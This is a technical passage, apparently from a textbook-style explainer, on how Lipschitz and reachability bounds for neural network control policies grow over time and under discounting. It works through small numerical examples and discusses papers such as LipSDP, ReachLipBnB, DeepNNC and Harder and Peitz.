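A Lyapunov exponent cannot replace the bound, because it describes infinitesimal deviations over infinite time, usually for typical starting points. A safety guarantee must cover finite errors over a finite horizon from every allowed start. The matrix $A$ has a negative exponent but still stretches some deviations by a factor of 1.7 before they shrink. An engineer can certify a growth estimate between the exponent and the bound, for example by using a separate constant for each step or region, as in the products of $L_t$ from the earlier derivation. Neumaier's integrated rate does the same in continuous time, but at each moment it still takes the worst value over all states in its range.

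Physical limits can also tighten the bound. If all reachable states lie within a distance $D$ of each other, the deviation can never exceed $D$. For the map above, $D = 1$, although the bound for the two runs that start a millionth apart is about $10^{24}$ at step 50. For the toy robot with the weak policy and an action error of 0.1 degrees, the bound at step 100 is 41 million degrees, but the floor stops the robot at 90 degrees. That cap is correct, but it cannot show that the robot stays upright, because the safe set ends at 10 degrees.

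## How loose the bound becomes for neural network controllers

We can read the Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$ directly off a linear policy, but for a neural network we have to estimate it from above, and any overestimate compounds with each step. An estimate twice the true value can multiply the final bound by several hundred after 20 steps and by millions after 50.

### Multiplying the layers

A standard feedforward network processes its input in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a weight matrix, adds fixed offsets, and applies a simple function, the *activation*, to every entry. Each such entry is a neuron. The common activation ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Its slope is 0 or 1, so it never increases the distance between two inputs, and the offsets don't either. Only the weight matrices can stretch a difference, which gives

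$$L_\pi \le \|W_1\|\,\|W_2\|\cdots\|W_k\|$$

for a network with $k$ weight matrices. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call this product arguably the most popular bound for large networks, because computing it takes little time. They also warn that it can be quite conservative.

Two neurons are enough to show why. Consider the policy

$$\pi(x) = -0.7\max(0, x) + 0.7\max(0, -x).$$

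One neuron is on for positive $x$ and the other for negative $x$, and the output is $-0.7x$ in both cases, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.7. The weights into the neurons are 1 and $-1$, with Euclidean norm $\sqrt2$, and the weights out are $-0.7$ and $0.7$, with norm $0.7\sqrt2$. The product of the norms is 1.4, twice the true constant, because it covers the case where both neurons are on at once, which never happens.

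In the loop $x' = 1.2x + u$, adding the separate constants gave 1.9 instead of the true 0.5. If the layer norms are used to bound the controller's constant, the sum becomes $1.2 + 1.4 = 2.6$. Over 20 steps, this raises the amplification factor from about 418,000 to 125 million.

The bound can loosen in this way at every layer. Suppose each of a network's ten hidden layers splits the signal into positive and negative parts, which the next layer recombines. The network still computes $-0.7x$, but the product of its layer norms is about 717.

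A ReLU network is linear, apart from an offset, on each region of inputs where the same neurons stay on. The exact constant is the largest norm among the linear maps on these regions. The two-neuron policy has two on-off patterns, both with slope 0.7, but a network with 32 neurons may have up to about four billion. Syed and Hu note that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so the running time of every known algorithm grows steeply on the hardest cases. Even with one hidden layer and one output, the squared slope is a quadratic function of the on-off choices. Maximising such functions includes, as a special case, max-cut, the problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

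### Semidefinite programs and faster formulas

A tighter bound has to use more information about the activations. Let two inputs to the network differ by $\Delta x$ and its outputs by $\Delta y$. At neuron $i$, let the value before the activation differ by $\Delta z_i$ and the value after it by $\Delta h_i$. Since the slope of ReLU lies between 0 and 1,

$$\Delta h_i\,(\Delta z_i - \Delta h_i) \ge 0.$$

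The product of layer norms uses only the weaker fact that $|\Delta h_i| \le |\Delta z_i|$, so it must also hold as a bound for activations with slope $-1$.

LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives each neuron a nonnegative multiplier $m_i$. It searches for the smallest $B$ for which

$$B^2\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta y\|^2 \ge 2\sum_i m_i\,\Delta h_i\,(\Delta z_i - \Delta h_i)$$

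holds for all values of $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$. The right side is never negative in the real network, so $B$ is a valid Lipschitz bound. The search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation in which a matrix built from the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same construction for activations with other slope limits.

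LipSDP doesn't improve the bound for the two-neuron policy. If both activations were the identity function, the network would compute $-1.4x$. The identity has slope 1 everywhere, so it satisfies the same inequality as ReLU, and any bound based only on that inequality, including LipSDP's, must be at least 1.4.

Changing the sign of one output weight makes the network compute $0.7\,\lvert x\rvert$. The product of the layer norms is still 1.4, but the two neurons' slopes now have opposite signs. Their combined slope is 0.7 times the difference between two numbers from 0 to 1, and LipSDP finds the exact Lipschitz constant, 0.7.

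| Bound | Network computing $-0.7x$ | Network computing $0.7\,\lvert x\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1.4 | 0.99 |
| LipSDP | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| Exact constant | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The matrix in LipSDP grows with the total number of neurons, which makes the method slow for deep and wide networks. ECLipsE-Fast, from 2024, goes through the layers one by one and sets the multipliers with a formula. Syed and Hu showed that this formula is the $c = 1$ case of a family with an adjustable number $c$ between 0 and 2 in each layer. For the network that computes $0.7\,\lvert x\rvert$, the bound is $0.99/\sqrt c$, which approaches the exact constant as $c$ approaches 2. For the network that computes $-0.7x$, $c = 1$ is the best choice, and the bound grows without limit as $c$ approaches 2. Every member of the family gives a valid bound, so one can compute several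 and keep the smallest.

A Lipschitz constant that only has to hold on a region can be smaller. If $x$ stays between 1 and 3, one of the two neurons is always off, and LipSDP can use its slope of 0 to obtain 0.7. But on any interval around zero, however narrow, both neurons may switch, and the bound returns to 1.4. This is a problem for a balancing controller, which spends most of its time near zero. Splitting the interval at zero solves it here, but a large network has too many switching points to split at all of them.

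### Analysing the network and the dynamics together

One can also avoid computing $L_\pi$ separately. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) analyse a linear system together with its neural network and any components known only approximately. A single semidefinite program for the whole system captures how the network and the dynamics interact, but it too grows with the number of neurons. They therefore split the condition into two parts, so that the size of the control part depends only on the widths of the last two layers and not on the network's depth. They then improve the result by updating the two parts alternately.

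Their guarantee limits total squared deviation instead of the deviation at each step. For two runs from the same start whose inputs differ by $d_t$, it has the form

$$\sum_t \|e_t\|^2 \le g^2 \sum_t \|d_t\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the incremental gain and $e_t$ the difference in the chosen output. If the output is the state and the inputs differ by action errors of at most $\varepsilon$, this implies $e_H \le g\,\varepsilon\sqrt H$. With $g = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the deviation at step 100 is at most 0.5.

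The bound grows with the square root of the horizon because all the deviation that the gain allows over the horizon could occur at a single step. For the contracting loop with $L = 0.95$, the gain is 20 and the bound at step 100 is 2, ten times the Grönwall bound. The gain is more useful when the loop is stable but the engineer cannot prove a Lipschitz constant below 1.

### The cart-pole experiment

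Even the exact Lipschitz constant describes a network poorly, because it measures how steep the policy can be but not how large the action can get. Suppose the system follows $x' = 0.5x + u + w$, where $w$ is a disturbance of at most 0.5, and a badly trained policy pushes the state away from zero by outputting $u = x$, cut off at $-1$ and 1. The policy's Lipschitz constant is 1 and the closed loop has $L = 1.5$, so the Grönwall bound grows without limit. But the action never exceeds 1, so if the state is within 3 of zero, the next state is within $1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3$, and the system never leaves this range. A steady disturbance of 0.5 drives the state towards 3.

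*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) turns this argument into an algorithm. The algorithm searches for a range of observations that the system can never leave. For each candidate range, a neural network verifier bounds every action the policy could take. The linear dynamics then determine which observations those actions and the allowed disturbances could produce over an infinite horizon. If all of them lie in the candidate range, the system stays there, by the same induction as for certificates that hold only in a region. Otherwise the algorithm enlarges the range and tries again, until it succeeds or the range exceeds a safety limit.

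For an unstable system, the policy is first written as a linear part plus a remainder. The linear part is combined with the dynamics, and the verifier is used only for the remainder. This preserves the sign of the feedback. In the two-neuron example, the linear part is $-0.7x$ and the remainder is zero, so the analysis starts from the true closed loop, whose constant is 0.5.

Their baseline makes the same decomposition but describes the remainder by a Lipschitz constant. This constant times the largest amplification the rest of the loop can produce must be below 1. Wang and colleagues proved that whenever the baseline succeeds, suitable ranges exist for their method too, but the cut-off policy above shows that the converse is false.

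The comparison used a linear approximation of cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. The controller was a three-layer ReLU network with 16 neurons per hidden layer, trained for two million steps. An adversary could change the measured pole angle by up to a fixed amount at every step, indefinitely. The safety requirement was a limit on the true angle.

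The baseline could certify a sensor error of at most 0.014 degrees, whatever the limit on the angle. With a limit of 0.7 degrees, the invariant-set method certified about 0.074 degrees, 5.3 times as much. Wang and colleagues knew of no tight upper bound on the local constant of the remainder, so they estimated it from samples, which can only underestimate it. This favored the baseline, because a correct upper bound would have made the gap at least as large. It also means that the baseline's result was not, strictly speaking, a certificate.

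For errors below 0.014 degrees, both methods agreed with the deviations that attacks on the controller could produce. Above that, the baseline also failed abruptly, giving no bound because its condition no longer held.

The attack gave the sensor error at each step its maximum size and the sign that pushed the final angle in the chosen direction. These signs came from a calculation of how an error at each step would affect the final angle, ignoring the rest of the policy. With errors of up to 0.07 degrees, a 50-second attack produced a deviation of 31.4 units of 0.014 degrees each, or about 0.44 degrees. With random errors of the same size, the largest deviation in a million steps was only 5.2 units, and the standard deviation was 1.1.

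The designed attack excited a resonance of the closed loop, which random errors almost never do for long enough to build up a large deviation. After watching the million random steps, more than five hours of simulated time, an engineer might have concluded that deviations almost never exceed 5.2 units. That limit may be a fair estimate for random noise, but it is too low by a factor of six for a sensor error timed to the pole's oscillation.

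The method worked in two further tests. The first used a linear model learned from 100 short runs of the nonlinear simulator, with an allowance for the model's error estimated by resampling the data. The certified region was close to the one for the known linear model, though resampling does not prove that the allowance was large enough. In the second test, the network's output was rounded to discrete levels. The rounded policy jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant, but a verifier can still bound its output over a range of inputs.

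Before certifying any networks, Wang and colleagues also found that many of those they had trained earned a perfect reward over the length of a training run but became unstable when the simulation continued. The reward over a finite run therefore did not show whether deviations would eventually die out. Training produced a more stable policy only after they changed the reward to penalise large states and actions.

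### Following a set instead of a constant

Reachability tools compute the reachable set step by step and bound the network only over the states in the current set. This avoids using one worst-case constant for the whole run, but a tool can still lose the benefit of feedback if it handles the state and the action separately.

In the two-neuron loop, suppose $x$ starts anywhere between $-1$ and 1. The action then lies between $-0.7$ and 0.7. A tool that combines every state with every action computes a next range from $-1.9$ to 1.9, but the true range is from $-0.5$ to 0.5. The computed range grows by a factor of 1.9 at each step, which equals the sum of the separate constants. After 20 steps, it runs from about $-376{,}000$ to 376,000.

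*Linear relaxation* keeps the connection between state and action. Between $-1$ and 1, ReLU satisfies

$$z \le \max(0,z) \le \frac{z+1}{2}.$$

Applying these limits to both neurons gives

$$-1.05x - 0.35 \le \pi(x) \le -1.05x + 0.35.$$

The tool adds $1.2x$ to both sides before it looks for the extremes. The next state is then at most $0.15x + 0.35$, which is never above 0.5, and the lower limit is likewise $-0.5$. These limits match the true range exactly, but the result depends on the choice of lines. Zero is also a valid lower limit for ReLU, and using it instead of $z$ widens the range for the next state to $-1.2$ to $1.2$.

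Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, applied linear relaxation to linear systems and compared it with an earlier semidefinite method, Reach-SDP. In their test system, a small network controls an object's position and speed by setting its acceleration. They also split the initial set into 16 cells and followed each cell separately. For a five-step problem, the error in the table is the area of the computed set divided by the area of the smallest box around the simulated states, minus 1.

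| Method | Computing time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation | 0.63 s | 848 |
| Reach-SDP | 20.3 s | 206 |
| Linear relaxation, 16 cells | 9.9 s | 19.9 |
| Reach-SDP, 16 cells | 347 s | 19.4 |

An error of 848 means the set is about 29 times too wide in each of the two coordinates, if both are equally loose. With 16 cells, the factor falls below 5. Of the four methods, only linear relaxation without splitting failed to verify the safety property in this example. Even for a network with ten hidden layers, it took less than 0.75 seconds, while Reach-SDP took more than 800.

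Other tools use Lipschitz constants, but multiply them by much smaller distances. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) replaces the network at each control step with a polynomial calculated from the network's values on a grid. A Lipschitz constant limits how far the network can differ from the polynomial between grid points, so the constant matters less when the points are closer together. The polynomial also preserves much of the relation between state and action, which an interval loses. *ReachNN* works for networks that mix several kinds of activation, but it was slower than the more specialised tools of the time.

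In *ReachLipBnB*, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2022) apply LipSDP to the whole closed-loop map in one direction at a time, so part of the feedback can cancel before they take a norm. For the two-neuron loop, this gives a constant of 1.2 instead of 2.6. It cannot give 0.5 because the slope condition also allows both neurons to be off, which would leave the system uncontrolled. The tool then calculates the next state at the centre of a box and adds the constant times the distance from the centre to a corner.

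The tool tightens the result by splitting the box. On the interval from $-1$ to 1, a single box gives an upper limit of 1.2, two give 0.85, and four give 0.675. With $n$ equal pieces, the limit is $0.5 + 0.7/n$, which approaches the true value of 0.5 as $n$ grows. But the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of coordinates. Ten pieces along each of six coordinates make a million boxes. ReachLipBnB needs fewer because it splits only the boxes that might contain the extreme value. On a problem like the one in the table, with a slightly larger network, it took between 1.0 and 1.5 seconds for five steps, depending on the required accuracy.

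### Skipping the intermediate sets

DeepNNC, the tool Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023) present in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, treats the state at a chosen time as a function of the starting state. It simulates the system from selected starting states and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the state at that time for the starting states between them. Because it doesn't carry a set from step to step, no overestimate from one step enters the next.

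The authors prove with Grönwall's inequality that such a constant exists. If the network updates its action every $\tau$ seconds, the constant grows during each interval by a factor of at most

$$(1 + L_a L_\pi \tau)\,\mathrm{e}^{L_x\tau},$$

where $L_x$ and $L_a$ are rates per second. With $L_x = L_a = 1$, $\tau = 0.1$ and the layer-norm estimate $L_\pi = 1.4$, the constant reaches about 100,000 after 50 intervals. With the true value of 0.7, it is about 4,400. Either value would require the tool to simulate an enormous number of starts.

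DeepNNC therefore estimates the constant by taking the steepest slope between simulated starts and multiplying it by a safety factor above 1. This is fast, but the bound is guaranteed only if the estimate is high enough. If the outcome changes sharply between two simulated starts, the tool may miss it. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method is sound, but the proof requires a valid constant. They argue that the estimate becomes valid in the limit of ever finer sampling, but a real computation stops before reaching that limit.

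On six benchmarks, DeepNNC took between 0.4 and 3.7 seconds, on average 768 times less than ReachNN*, the faster successor of ReachNN. On one benchmark, it computed a set with an area of 7.8, compared with 21 for Verisig 2.0 and 145 for ReachNN*. Simulations from a grid of 1,000 starting states covered an area of only 0.3. Some of the gap between 0.3 and 7.8 may be states that the grid missed.

### How wrapping brings the growth back

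Tools that work step by step have to store each reachable set as a simple shape, such as a box, which causes the wrapping effect described in the previous section. Each box includes states the system can't reach, and these make the next box larger even when the bounds on the network are exact.

The position-and-speed loop from that section, whose matrix has a Euclidean norm of 1.42, shows how much it matters. Suppose a tool knows the loop exactly and always uses the smallest possible box with sides along the axes. To find the size of the next box, it has to replace every entry of the matrix by its absolute value:

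$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.075 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The spectral radius of this new matrix is 1.08, so the boxes eventually grow by 8 percent per step. If the first box has the same width in both coordinates, the box after 50 steps is about 42 times as wide in position as the first, while the true range of positions has shrunk to less than a millionth of its original width. A growth factor of 1.08 per step is still far better than 1.42, but these boxes also become useless over a long enough horizon.

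A shape that suits the loop avoids the problem. The ellipse of the weighted norm from the previous section shrinks by 26 percent at every step and needs no enlargement. For a neural network controller, nobody knows the ideal shape in advance. ReachLipBnB simulates sample runs and rotates its boxes to match the directions in which the states spread out. Everett and colleagues allow shapes with more sides, which fit the set better, but the computing time grows in proportion to the number of sides.

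In *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) keep axis-aligned boxes but compute them very quickly. They simulate the lower and upper corners of the box as one system with twice as many state variables, so a single simulation produces a box for every moment. They use linear relaxation to bound the network's output.

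For linear dynamics, Jafarpour and colleagues prove that one should add the effects of the dynamics and the network before separating positive from negative entries. Suppose one coordinate affects the rate of change of another with a coefficient of 1, and the network contributes $-0.8$. Adding these first makes the box widen at a rate of 0.2 times its width in the influencing coordinate, compared with 1.8 times if they are handled separately. They also divide the initial set and the later boxes into smaller ones, which limits both wrapping and the error in the network bounds, because linear relaxation is more accurate over a small box.

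These early tools mostly handled short runs of small systems. Everett and colleagues followed a simulated quadrotor with six state variables for 12 steps, or 1.2 seconds, which took 4.9 seconds to compute. Entesari and colleagues used the same horizon for their quadrotor. Every method in Everett and colleagues' comparison became less accurate as the number of steps increased. Zhang and colleagues analysed an airplane model with 12 state variables over two seconds, starting from a small part of the initial set, and concluded that its controller was unsafe.

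The 2026 method that analyses the network and the dynamics together searches for a guarantee that holds for all time, so it has no horizon limit. But if its conditions fail, it gives no bound, even for the first few seconds. A step-by-step tool can still prove that the system stays safe during those seconds, which may be enough for a short manoeuvre.

### Training policies with a small constant

One remedy for a large $L_\pi$ is to limit it during training. Al Makdah and colleagues choose the policy that best matches an expert's recorded actions while keeping its Lipschitz constant at or below a set limit. The limit reduces the effect of sensor errors on the action. It also prevents the policy from changing abruptly between recorded states, which lets them bound its error at states the expert never visited.

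A smaller Lipschitz constant makes verification easier too. Entesari and colleagues trained a second network with a lower constant for their position-and-speed problem. At the strictest accuracy setting, the number of boxes their tool had to examine fell from about 8,800 to 2,900. Computing time fell only from 1.5 to 1.2 seconds, so other parts of the calculation must have taken most of the time.

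Al Makdah and colleagues tested their policies on a standard linear control problem and a wheeled robot. In these tests, policies that were more robust to sensor errors always performed worse without errors. They suggest that this trade-off may be general. Their theory also assumes that some Lipschitz policy stabilises the system exponentially. If the limit on the Lipschitz constant is too low, the best policy that satisfies it may not stabilise the system.

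To see when a lower constant helps, suppose the policy is $u = -a(x + s)$, where $s$ is a sensor error of at most 1. The table gives the largest deviation that such errors can eventually cause in a stable and an unstable system.

| Policy constant $a$ | Stable system, $x' = 0.8x + u$ | Unstable system, $x' = 1.2x + u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.78 | 1.4 |

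In the stable system, a lower constant reduces the effect of sensor errors, but it also makes the controller correct real deviations more slowly. With $a = 0.1$, 70 percent of a deviation remains after each step, compared with 10 percent for $a = 0.7$. In the unstable system, a lower constant increases the effect of sensor errors, as it did for the toy robot's weak policy.

How the training method enforces the limit also affects performance. If it restricts the product of the layer norms to 0.7, a network with the two-neuron form above can reach a true slope of only 0.35. In the unstable system, sensor errors could then cause a deviation of 2.3 instead of 1.4, solely because the product overestimates the constant. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) bases its limit on the LipSDP condition instead, which generally gives tighter estimates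 than the product of norms and so lets the network use more of the allowed slope. For these two neurons, LipSDP would make no difference, since it also gives an estimate of 1.4 for a true slope of 0.7.

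## What discounting does to the growth

When $\gamma L$ is below 1, the weights $\gamma^t$ in a discounted return shrink fast enough to offset the exponential growth of the state deviation. A small action error then has only a small effect on the return, even in a loop where the deviation grows without limit.

### The discounted loss

Suppose the reward depends only on the state and has Lipschitz constant $L_r$. At step $t$ the perturbed run then earns at most $L_r e_t$ less than the nominal run. With no deviation at the start, the weighted losses add up to at most

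$$L_r\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t e_t \;\le\; L_r L_a\varepsilon\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\frac{(\gamma L)^t-\gamma^t}{L-1}.$$

If $\gamma L$ is below 1, the two geometric series converge to $1/(1-\gamma L)$ and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Their difference contains a factor $L-1$ that cancels the denominator, so the discounted loss is at most

$$\frac{L_r L_a\varepsilon\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma L)}.$$

The formula also holds at $L=1$. (If the reward depends on the action too, each action error also changes the reward directly. This adds at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ times the reward's Lipschitz constant in the action.)

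For the running example, with $L_r=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the loss is at most about 1.64. With $L=1$ instead of 1.05, it is at most 0.9. These loss bounds differ by a factor of less than 2, even though the deviation bounds for the same two loops at step 200 are 3,460 and 2, which differ by a factor of more than 1,700.

Most of the loss comes early. Step 13 contributes the most, 0.045. Step 100 adds only about 0.0007, although the deviation bound there is 26, and all the steps after it together add about 0.012.

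A discount factor closer to 1 gives more weight to the later steps:

| $\gamma$ | $L = 0.95$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.64 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 76 |
| 0.99 | 17 | 99 | no limit |

The last column rises so quickly because $\gamma L$ goes from 0.945 to 0.9975 to 1.0395, crossing the threshold of 1. This threshold is reached at $L=1/\gamma$, which is 1.11 for $\gamma=0.9$ but only 1.01 for $\gamma=0.99$. For the HalfCheetah controller that Albool and Shoukry trained with $\gamma=0.98$ and 20 steps per second, it is reached when deviations grow by about 50 percent per second.

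### The slope of the value function

The *value function* $V(x)$ is the discounted return when the run starts at $x$ and follows a fixed policy. Two starting states a distance $d$ apart lead to states at most $L^t d$ apart after $t$ steps, so if $\gamma L$ is below 1,

$$|V(x)-V(y)| \;\le\; L_r d\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}(\gamma L)^t \;=\; \frac{L_r}{1-\gamma L}\,d.$$

Here $L_r$ is the Lipschitz constant of the closed-loop reward $r(x,\pi(x))$, which includes the effect of the state on the action. In the running example with $\gamma=0.9$, the value function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 18.2.

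Adding up the effects of the individual action errors gives a second derivation of the discounted loss. An action error at step $t$ moves the next state by at most $L_a\varepsilon$, which changes the return from that state on by at most $L_rL_a\varepsilon/(1-\gamma L)$. Discounting multiplies this change by $\gamma^{t+1}$, and summing these weights over all steps gives the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$.

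Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, use a similar argument for imitation learning. They bound the difference between the expert's and the imitator's returns by the average action error on the expert's states, times $L_Q/(1-\gamma)$. Here $L_Q$ is the Lipschitz constant of the imitator's action-value function, which gives the return when the first action is chosen freely and the imitator chooses the rest. As in the perturbed-loop bound, the error is measured on the expert's states and the constant comes from the imitator's loop.

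### Assuming that the value function is Lipschitz

Many proofs assume that $\gamma L$ is below 1. *DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) trains a neural network to compress observations, such as the 33,600 pixels of an Atari screen, into a short list of numbers. The network also learns to predict rewards and the next compressed state. The paper bounds the difference between returns in this learned model and the real returns. If the reward predictions are exact, the bound has the form derived above, with the error in predicting the next state in place of $L_a\varepsilon$.

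They assume that the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the model's transitions is below $1/\gamma$, which limits how fast trajectories from nearby states can diverge. They call this assumption relatively strong and point out that it is unnecessary if every episode ends after a finite time. The sum of $(\gamma L)^t$ over an episode is then finite for any $L$, but it may be large. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $L=1.05$, it is about 58,600 over 200 steps.

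For the optimal policy, Gelada and colleagues need only the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under a fixed action, which corresponds to $L_x$. This is enough because an agent that starts at $y$ could copy the actions that are best from $x$, and its optimal return is at least as high as the return from copying. The bound on the steepness of the value function therefore holds however sharply the policy reacts to the state. But it still requires $\gamma L_x<1$, which excludes the toy robot, with $L_x=1.5$, for every $\gamma$ of two thirds or more.

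Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, face the same restriction. They train a simulator against an adversary that looks for policies whose simulated and real returns differ most. Their guarantees for continuous states assume that the value function is Lipschitz. An appendix derives its constant from the separate constants of the reward, the dynamics and the policy, provided that

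$$\gamma\,(L_x+L_aL_\pi)<1.$$

This sum ignores corrective feedback. In the earlier loop the sum is 1.9, so the condition fails for any $\gamma$ above 0.53, even though the true constant is 0.5 and the value function is Lipschitz for every discount factor.

Maran and colleagues call a similar condition very demanding and often unrealistic. It holds only if $\gamma$ is well below 1, the dynamics pull all states together under the same actions, or the policy hardly reacts to the state. Practitioners usually choose $\gamma$ close to 1, and a policy that hardly reacts to the state has little control.

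The continuous-time condition can be misleading for a different reason. It uses the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, which does not distinguish growing deviations from shrinking ones. *Discounted reachability* scores a run by its discounted safety margins instead of a sum of rewards. For the weight $\mathrm{e}^{-\gamma t}$, where $\gamma$ is now a rate, *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) proves that the resulting value function is Lipschitz if the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is below $\gamma$. The motor loop $\dot x=-100x$ would therefore need a discount rate above 100 per second to meet the condition, although its deviations vanish almost at once.

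### When the deviation reaches its limit

If $\gamma L$ is above 1, the series diverges and the argument gives no bound. But physical states are often bounded. If no two states are more than $D$ apart, the deviation cannot exceed $D$, and the weights keep shrinking.

Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, combine these two limits. Suppose two runs start a distance $d$ apart. Their distance is at most $L^t d$, which reaches $D$ after

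$$\tau=\frac{\ln(D/d)}{\ln L}$$

steps. Before $\tau$, the proof uses the exponential bound, and the terms of the sum grow like $(\gamma L)^t$. From $\tau$ on it uses $D$, and the terms shrink like $\gamma^t$. The sum therefore depends mainly on the weight that is left at step $\tau$:

$$\gamma^\tau=\left(\frac dD\right)^{\beta},\qquad \beta=\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\ln L}.$$

The complete result for a reward with constant $L_r$ is

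$$|V(x)-V(y)| \;\le\; \frac{L_r}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{\ln L}{\ln(\gamma L)}\,D^{1-\beta}\,d^{\,\beta}.$$

A function that satisfies such a bound is *Hölder continuous* with exponent $\beta$. An exponent of 1 is Lipschitz continuity. With a smaller exponent, the function is still continuous but may be infinitely steep. For $L=1.05$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the exponent is 0.206, so starting two runs ten times closer together reduces the bound by only 38 percent. The proof also covers random systems if the average distance between two runs grows by at most a factor of $L$ per step.

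Splitting the sum also works for action errors. The table compares the running example at $\gamma=0.9$, where the formula needs no limit on the states, and at $\gamma=0.99$, with the deviation limited to at most 1.

| Effect of one step's error, $L_a\varepsilon$ | Loss at $\gamma=0.9$, no limit on the deviation | Loss at $\gamma=0.99$, deviation at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.64 | 79 |
| 0.001 | 0.16 | 54 |
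| 0.0001 | 0.016 | 35 |

Making the actions a hundred times more accurate reduces the loss bound a hundredfold below the threshold, but above it the bound stays at more than a third of its original value. Maran and colleagues prove the corresponding result for imitation. The loss is at most of order $\varepsilon^\alpha$ for any $\alpha$ below a critical exponent, and no general bound can have an exponent above it. Their critical exponent has the same form as $\beta$ but uses the separately added constants, so it can be much smaller than the exponent for the true closed loop.

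Exactly at the threshold, every step before $\tau$ contributes the same amount, and the bound is

$$\frac{L_r}{1-\gamma}\,d\left(\ln\frac Dd+1\right).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, $D=1$ and $L_r=1$, the bound is 0.56 for $d=0.01$ and 0.079 for $d=0.001$. Making the difference ten times smaller still makes the bound about seven times smaller, so the return does not suddenly become erratic at $L=1/\gamma$.

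### Two systems that come close to the bound

In continuous time, Harder and Peitz show that their bound is tight for rewards that are linear in the state. In the system that attains it, a positive state grows by a factor of $L$ per unit of time until it reaches $D$, then stays there. A run that starts at zero stays at zero, and a run that starts slightly above zero follows the two parts of the proof exactly.

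They also give a discrete example, $F(x)=x^L$ on the interval from 0 to 1, with the state itself as the reward. A run that starts at 1 stays there, while one that starts below 1 falls towards 0. For $L=1.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, starting at 1 has a value of 10 and starting at 0.999 has a value of about 8.05, so lowering the start by 0.001 reduces the return by almost a fifth. At $\gamma=0.5$, where $\gamma L$ is 0.75, the values are 2 and about 1.996.

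Each system's value function is infinitely steep at a single point, an unstable equilibrium, although neither system is chaotic. An ordinary controller can also have such a point. The toy robot under its weak policy has one where it is perfectly upright.

### A value function with no slope anywhere

Harder and Peitz take an example from a 1983 paper by Masaya Yamaguti and Masayoshi Hata, in which the state follows the chaotic map $F(x)=4x(1-x)$ and the reward is again the state. The value function is continuous but nowhere differentiable for every $\gamma$ from one half up to 1.

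A change of variable shows where the one half comes from. Write $x=\sin^2\theta$. Since $4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta=\sin^2 2\theta$, one step of the map simply doubles $\theta$, and the value function becomes

$$V=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\sin^2(2^t\theta)=\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}-\frac12\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\cos(2^{t+1}\theta).$$

The last sum is a Weierstrass function, the classic example of a continuous curve without slopes. Each term has waves half as wide as the one before and $\gamma$ times as high, so they are $2\gamma$ times as steep. G. H. Hardy proved in 1916 that such a sum has no slope anywhere when $2\gamma \ge 1$.

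The map's Lipschitz constant is 4, so the condition $\gamma L<1$ fails for $\gamma\ge 1/4$. For $\gamma$ between $1/4$ and $1/2$, the value function is infinitely steep only at 0 and 1 and has a finite slope everywhere between them. The threshold of $1/4$ given by the Lipschitz constant therefore applies to the steepest points, while the Lyapunov exponent, $\ln 2$, gives a threshold of $1/2$ for typical points.

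### The Lyapunov exponent and policy gradients

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, state the threshold in terms of the largest Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above $\ln(1/\gamma)$, the value function is Hölder continuous with exponent $\ln(1/\gamma)/\lambda$. This is the exponent of Harder and Peitz with $\lambda$ in place of $\ln L$.

The replacement requires an additional assumption, because a Lyapunov exponent describes only infinitesimal deviations in the long run. Wang and colleagues assume that two runs starting a small distance $d$ apart are at most $K d\,\mathrm{e}^{\lambda t}$ apart at every step, for some fixed $K$. They also assume that the states stay in a bounded region, and they split the sum at the step where the deviation reaches the scale of that region.

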